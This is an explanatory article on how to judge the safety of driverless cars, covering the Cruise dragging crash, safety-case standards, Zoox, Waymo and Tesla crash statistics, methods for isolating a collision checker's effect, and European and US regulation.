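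Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Their report, which Cruise published in January 2024, attributed the dragging to the software misclassifying the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, but in this case it should have stayed where it was. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't classify or track them.

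The car pulled over to prevent another accident. Moving to the kerb is often the right response to a minor bump, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. In this case, pulling over caused some of the worst harm. A collision checker that looks for objects in the car's path would not have rejected the manoeuvre, because the woman was beneath the car and the way to the kerb was clear.

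Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. Software can follow the same principle without understanding the scene. If the car has hit something and the software can't tell where it went, the car should stay put, turn on its hazard lights and call for help. It will then block a lane, often for something as minor as a dropped box. But on a city street a car behind has a good chance of stopping, and a person under the wheels can't get clear. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that the cars would remain stationary after a crash of this kind.

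## What crash records and safety cases can show

The Cruise car and Uber's test car both had software meant to prevent collisions, and the outcome of each crash depended on how the company had set up, tested and supervised that software. A diagram of the software would not have revealed the fault that made the Cruise car drag a woman along the street. It also would not have shown that the operator of Uber's car was streaming a television programme, or that Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

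Some safety researchers, including Khastgir, don't rank written rules against learned policies. Koopman told Shirouzu that Wayve's way of handling unusual situations is one approach, and that others may also succeed. But he expects that deploying driverless cars safely across the United States will take at least a decade.

### Judging the whole system

Suppose two companies install identical checkers. One recalibrates its sensors every night, while the other lets a lidar drift by half a degree. At 60 m, that error shifts a cyclist's measured position about half a metre to the side, which may be enough for the checker to approve a trajectory that hits her. The first company also suspends service when it expects floods, and trains its remote staff to recognise a car that has stopped in a dangerous place. The two fleets would have different crash rates despite sharing an architecture, and a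 fleet with a quite different design could match the lower rate.

UL 4600, a safety standard that Koopman helped to write, first appeared in 2020. It requires a developer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument has to cover maintenance, operations and what the company learns after launch, as well as the driving software. The standard doesn't prescribe an architecture or a maximum crash rate, so a company could meet it with or without a hand-written checker if it could support its claims.

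ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, which ISO 26262 leaves out. Examples are a camera that works poorly in low sun and a driver who trusts a Level 2 system too much. Developers have to reduce known hazards and search for unknown ones. A checker may deal with a known hazard, but developers still have to look for situations its rules don't cover, such as the smoke in Las Vegas.

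The most convincing reason not to judge a car by its override alone is that its safety also depends on other protections, but companies can misuse this argument. In its European filing, Tesla objects to evaluating FSD solely on how well it carries out manoeuvres, because driver monitoring, driver education and warnings also keep people safe. That is a fair description of a Level 2 system, but it can't support the case for a robotaxi, because most of those protections require a driver.

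Companies can avoid questions about a system's parts by pointing to the performance of the whole. A useful safety case states what each part contributes. If the case relies on a checker to stop 99% of dangerous trajectories, the company needs evidence for that figure, not just a low crash rate for the vehicle.

### Zoox's miles per event

In its safety case framework, Zoox estimates the risk of the whole system as the number of miles its robotaxis would drive, on average, between collisions, between injuries and between deaths. It counts harm to anyone involved and combines the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the company's operations. Operational risks include mistakes by remote staff, who can suggest a route but don't drive the car. Zoox updates the estimate before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, and the result has to meet Zoox's target.

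In an invented example, the software causes 0.5 injuries per million miles, the vehicle 0.1 and operations 0.2. The total is 0.8, or one injury every 1.25 million miles. A better checker halves the software's share, which lowers the total to 0.55, or one injury about every 1.8 million miles. But if the checker also stops the car more often, and the extra stops raise the operational risk to 0.3, the total is 0.65, or one injury about every 1.5 million miles. A company that measured the software alone would overestimate the improvement.

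Zoox gets its estimates from simulation and road data. One kind of simulation searches for the conditions in which a collision is most likely, then weights the results by how often the fleet meets those conditions. Another replays recorded drives through the latest software. Because some scenes are hard to simulate accurately, Zoox stages them on closed courses. It then tests the new software on public roads with people monitoring it.

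Zoox concedes that a measure based on severity and likelihood is "not sufficient to cover rare collision avoidance scenarios". In the example above, suppose the car injures someone every time it meets a situation that comes up once in 50 million miles. That adds only 0.02 injuries per million miles to a total of 0.8. The average distance between injuries falls from 1.25 million to 1.22 million miles, a change too small to notice.

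An override exists largely for situations like that one. Zoox therefore keeps a separate set of simulated tests for rare scenarios, especially those involving pedestrians and cyclists. In these tests, the robotaxi must do at least as well as a nominal human driver. The tests are a sensible addition, but their value depends on which scenarios Zoox included and how good a driver it chose for comparison.

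Zoox says only that it aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers. The Next Web points out that the company doesn't define "significantly" or publish its fleet's current safety figure. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the fleet meets that aim.

### The independent study of Waymo

The best outside evidence about driverless cars comes from an IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It compared the crashes of Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024.

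Most of the work in comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers was counting crashes the same way for both. Self-driving companies have to report even minor crashes to NHTSA, while human drivers often report nothing. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. The researchers removed duplicate records and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads under automated control. They then read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, for example, but not those in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

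Only 22% of 736 crashes passed this test. Waymo accounted for 89 of them, including 64 without a human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the human rate at 4.06.

| Comparison with human drivers | Waymo's rate per mile |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
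| Injury crashes | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |
| Phoenix, all crashes | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles, all crashes | 71% lower |
| San Francisco, all crashes | 35% lower |
| Austin, all crashes | 4% higher |

Chance could easily explain the Austin result, since Waymo had driven little there, but it can't explain the overall result. With 64 crashes, the 95% range for the overall reduction is roughly 60 to 76%, if the human rate is exact. Misread descriptions are also unlikely to explain the reduction, because Waymo would have needed more than three times as many reportable crashes to match the human rate.

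Waymo's cars are hit from behind less often than human-driven cars, which also suggests that they don't often brake hard for no reason. An overcautious checker could still be causing some of these crashes while smooth driving prevents more.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways at the time, so the results can't show how they perform there. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Many of Waymo's cars also drive empty, so a crash puts fewer people at risk.

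Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. These empty miles probably explain only a little of the difference in injuries. Suppose that in 40% of human drivers' injury crashes, the only people hurt are in the driver's own car. If half of a fleet's miles were empty, about 20% of its injury crashes would become crashes without injuries. Correcting for that would reduce the 81% figure to about 76%.

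### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo's newer figures cover a much longer distance: 271.3 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives Waymo's rate as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404.

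Waymo chose the human crash rate it compares itself with, and that choice matters more than the number of miles. Loupia (2026) notes in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that Waymo adjusts the human rate for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. The correction is reasonable because Waymo has to report its own crashes. The result is also close to that of Teoh and colleagues, who used a different method on an earlier, smaller set of miles.

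Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, chance could have kept the count low, but even a true average of nine would be about 85% below the human figure.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing new, sensor-filled cars with the average car on the road, which may be old and have a distracted driver, mostly shows how well emergency braking works. If so, a simple override might explain most of Waymo's record. That is hard to believe, because ordinary AEB prevented few injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists in the PARTS results, whereas Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. Much of that reduction could still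 come from an override far better than AEB, or from a planner that seldom needs an override.

In the same article, Koopman objects that dashboards of totals can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. The California DMV barred Waymo from freeways because its cars had entered closed lanes. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* reports that NHTSA is examining Tesla's robotaxis over reports of speeding near schools. None of these incidents involved a crash, so they would not appear in a count of injuries.

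### How many miles without a death

Deaths are the harm people most want to compare, and they are rare enough to make comparison difficult. US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. If a fleet had the same rate, its chance of driving m miles without a death would be

e^(−0.000000012 × m)

To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet does better, a company needs enough death-free miles to bring that chance down to 5%. This gives

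m = 3.0 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles

NHTSA estimates that the 2025 rate was closer to 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which raises the requirement to about 272 million miles without a fatality. As human driving gets safer, a new fleet must drive more miles to show that it is safer than human drivers.

| Deaths in the fleet's record | Miles needed at 1.2 per 100 million | Miles needed at 1.1 per 100 million |
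|---|---|---|
| None | 250 million | 272 million |
| One | 395 million | 431 million |
| Two | 525 million | 572 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in the first row, but its record isn't free of deaths if every fatal crash involving one of its cars counts. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was killed by another car, whose driver fled. The national rate includes deaths whoever was to blame, so a company can't fairly leave such deaths out of its own count, even though few people would blame the Waymo for this one.

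The national rate is also a poor benchmark for robotaxis. It includes drunk drivers, as well as motorways and rural roads, where speeds are higher. It counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, whereas a company's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. A fair benchmark would cover the same streets and count involvement in the same way. Loupia reports that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

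Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' objection that testing has to restart after a software change also applies here. At about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo takes well over a year to drive 250 million miles, and it changes its software many times while doing so. A long record is good evidence about how the company develops and runs its cars, but weaker evidence about a recently installed checker.

### Tesla's robotaxis and supervised cars

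Tesla released its robotaxi safety report in October 2026. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* summarises the results. From 22 January to 18 October, the cars drove 3.1 million miles with no safety employee on board. Some reports give 3.3 million, which comes from a live counter on Tesla's page. Tesla reports no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists.

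Tesla also estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, so readers can judge how much evidence each count of zero provides.

| Event | Expected with human drivers | Chance that average human drivers would have none |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 9.1 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 59% |
| Death, at 1.2 per 100 million miles | 0.04 | 96% |

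The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. It left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. If half of the 9.1 human crashes also began with someone else's contact, the fair comparison would be with about 4.6 crashes, and the chance of having none would rise to 1 in 95, which would still be encouraging. The last two rows offer almost no evidence either way, although collisions with pedestrians are among the main reasons to have an override.

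AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI and then edited, counts 43 federal reports of Tesla robotaxi crashes. The cars' median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* also counts 43 and adds that the robotaxi service doesn't use highways. Some of the crashes happened with a safety monitor on board, but Tesla's figure of 3.1 million miles excludes those trips, so dividing 43 by that figure would give a misleading crash rate.

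Fortune (2026) reported a much worse earlier estimate for Tesla in February. Electrek had calculated one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers crash. That count included a car backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph, a crash few drivers would report. If 22% of the crashes were serious enough to report, as in the IIHS study, the rate would be one every 259,000 miles, close to that study's human rate of one every 246,000. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as a crash, but this calculation doesn't show that Tesla matched human drivers, because the 22% comes from other companies' cars.

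Tesla has far more data on FSD under human supervision. It reports that over about 1.9 billion miles in North America in 2025, Teslas using supervised FSD had 40 to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and 48 to 59% fewer minor ones. Compared with older Teslas that lack those features, the reduction in major collisions is 71 to 90%, but this partly reflects the age of the cars, so the first comparison is better.

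That comparison has the same weaknesses as Tesla's AEB figures, because drivers choose when to use FSD and can correct its mistakes. Tesla does separate the results by road type, which removes one source of error. About 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. That difference alone would have made the overall AEB rate 15% lower with FSD, even if FSD and manual drivers had triggered AEB equally often on each road type.

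Tesla's comparison with the average American driver is weaker. Government data don't divide crashes between highways and other roads as Tesla does, so Tesla splits the national average in the same proportions as crashes in its own manually driven cars. If Tesla owners crash three times as often off the highway as on it, Tesla assumes that all drivers do. The company acknowledges that such assumptions could raise or lower its figure for the national average, and regards the comparison within its own fleet as more direct.

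In Europe, Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD and recorded no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". Even if they had never intervened, that record could not rule out a rate of one such collision every 265,000 miles.

### Why company records can't isolate an override

It is tempting to rank these fleets and credit the best record to the best override. Too many other things differ.

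| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla robotaxi | Tesla FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sensors | Cameras, radar, lidar | Cameras, radar, lidar, infrared | Cameras | Cameras |
| Where it drives | Across large service areas | Mostly between fixed destinations | City streets in Texas and Florida | Wherever the driver chooses |
| Person supervising in the car | No | No | Not in the miles Tesla reports | Yes |
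| Layer that can overrule the planner | Validation layer | Collision checker | Unconfirmed | AEB and the driver |
| Approximate miles | 271 million | 3 million | 3.1 million | 1.9 billion in 2025 |

The fleets also differ in maps, speeds, weather and maintenance. Four fleets give only four crash rates, which are too few to separate the effects of eight or more differences. More fleets would help only if some had similar cars and streets and differed mainly in the hard-coded override.

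Human drivers' crash rates vary considerably by city. Waymo's human benchmark for Phoenix through 2025 is 1.98 injury crashes per million miles, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The benchmark for all its cities in the newer report is nearly twice as high, at 3.77. A fleet that matched human drivers everywhere could therefore nearly halve its crash rate by moving to Phoenix, without driving any better than humans do there.

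Zoox's record isn't enough to calculate a crash rate. The Next Web reports that NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026. The company has driven about 3 million autonomous miles, but the two totals cover different periods, and many of the collisions were probably trivial. In the IIHS study, which ended in 2024, only ten Zoox crashes were serious enough for a person to report. IIHS couldn't calculate a rate from these because companies don't have to disclose their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it.

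Limited services also leave out some of the hardest driving. Understanding Robots argues that only large, driverless commercial services produce really informative crash data, because a company may choose easy routes and a safety driver changes what happens. Regulators would like this data before they allow such a service, when it isn't yet available. The writer took five nearly faultless rides with three companies in San Francisco but regarded them as weak evidence, since even a mediocre system should get through 100 rides without a serious mistake.

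### Tests that would isolate it

The cleanest experiment would give half of one company's cars the override and leave it out of the rest. It would be slow as well as unethical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two crash rates, r₁ and r₂, at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

7.8 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

million miles, with the rates given per million miles. Suppose the override keeps injury crashes at Waymo's 0.67 and removing it would raise them by 10%. Each group would need about 2.5 billion miles. At 50 million miles a quarter, the whole fleet would take about 25 years. If removing the override doubled the rate, 35 million miles per group would be enough, but the cars without it would have about 23 extra injury crashes.

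Replaying recorded drives in simulation lets engineers test a collision checker without risking a real crash. They find each moment when the checker overruled the planner, restart the scene there, let the planner carry out the rejected trajectory, and compare the result with what the checker did. Suppose a checker intervened 1,000 times. If 30 of the replayed scenes end in a collision with the checker off and six do with it on, the checker reduced collisions by 24, and at least 970 interventions weren't needed to prevent one.

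The result of replaying a drive with the collision checker switched off depends on the simulator. Other drivers in the recording reacted to a car that braked, and the simulator has to predict how they would have reacted if it hadn't. The replay should also start from raw sensor data, so that it includes people the perception system missed. Engineers also need to replay crashes and close calls in which the checker did nothing, or they will measure its false alarms but overlook its misses. Zoox already replays drives to test new software, so it could probably compare replays with its collision checker on and off.

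Published intervention counts would be easier to produce but harder to interpret. A fall from 100 interventions per million miles to ten could occur because the planner improved, the checker became less sensitive, or the cars moved to easier streets. The counts would be much more useful if companies also reported the reason for each intervention, the fallback the car used, and whether a reviewer later found a real hazard.

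Staged tests can produce emergencies that are rare in ordinary driving. In 2022, Waymo described one such method, Collision Avoidance Testing. Its engineers drew on human crash data, Waymo's own driving and expert knowledge to collect conflicts started by other road users. They ran the software through these conflicts in simulation, and some of the simulations were built from sensor data recorded on a test track. The software had to do at least as well as a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger, a much higher standard than the average driver meets.

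In related work that year on reconstructed fatal crashes in Arizona, Waymo reported that its software avoided 75% of the collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 62.5% and 84% for the model of an attentive driver. Waymo ran these tests itself on a small set of crashes, and it has since replaced the software, so the percentages don't describe its present cars.

The method is still a good starting point. Waymo scored the driving system as a whole, but it could rerun the same conflicts without the validation layer. The difference in scores would show the layer's contribution. An outside body could keep some of the conflicts from developers so they couldn't train on them. It could also add harmless scenes, since a validation layer that brakes for everything would score very well on a test made up only of emergencies.

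### What regulators require

European rules put these questions to a company before its cars go on sale. Tesla says FSD (Supervised) is incompatible with UN Regulation 171, the rules for driver assistance under human supervision, partly because of the way its neural network chooses a trajectory. The exemptions it has asked for are more specific:

- On highways, the car may start manoeuvres itself without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, as long as it can watch their eyes.
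- The same applies on other roads.
- The car may start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver to pay attention.
- It may corner harder than the regulation allows.
- It may sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic.

None of Tesla's requests is for permission to leave out a collision rule, and a hand-coded system could need all the same permissions. Germany has approved the Mercedes system, which includes Nvidia's end-to-end model, under the UN driver-assistance rules, so learned driving by itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Tesla's third request raises a more practical concern. It reports that in 2.5% of 513 million lane changes, the driver had received a monitoring warning within the previous seven seconds. That is almost 13 million lane changes made when the driver may have been least ready to intervene.

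Tesla made its request under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which covers new technology that existing rules don't allow. The manufacturer has to show that its vehicle is at least as safe as the rules require. A national authority can then approve it provisionally for its own territory while the EU decides. On 25 October 2026, Tesla Mag reported that FSD (Supervised) was still waiting for European approval.

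UN negotiators have been working on a separate regulation for cars that need no supervision. Under its drafts, manufacturers would need a safety case and a safety management system, which authorities would audit alongside track and road tests. Manufacturers would also have to monitor their vehicles in service and report problems. This approach is close to the whole-system view, and it lets a company use written rules, a learned policy or both. How well it works depends largely on whether auditors have the skill and access to challenge a claim about a checker.

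In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA usually acts through investigations and recalls after something has gone wrong. Many of those standards concern equipment. Zoox needed exemptions from some of them, and Tesla Mag mentions an NHTSA proposal for vehicles without steering wheels. FMVSS 127 covers emergency braking, but not whether a robotaxi plans safely before an emergency begins.

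NHTSA also plans performance standards for automated driving. No new company could show before launch that it met a maximum death rate, though that standard would be the easiest to explain. NHTSA could instead start with staged tests, then limit fleet size and relax the limits as miles accumulate. That would work only if companies had to report their mileage, which IIHS has asked for as part of a national reporting system. NHTSA could ask for checker interventions in the same report. Any car with a checker can log them, because the checker has to trigger a fallback or choose another path each time it rejects a trajectory.
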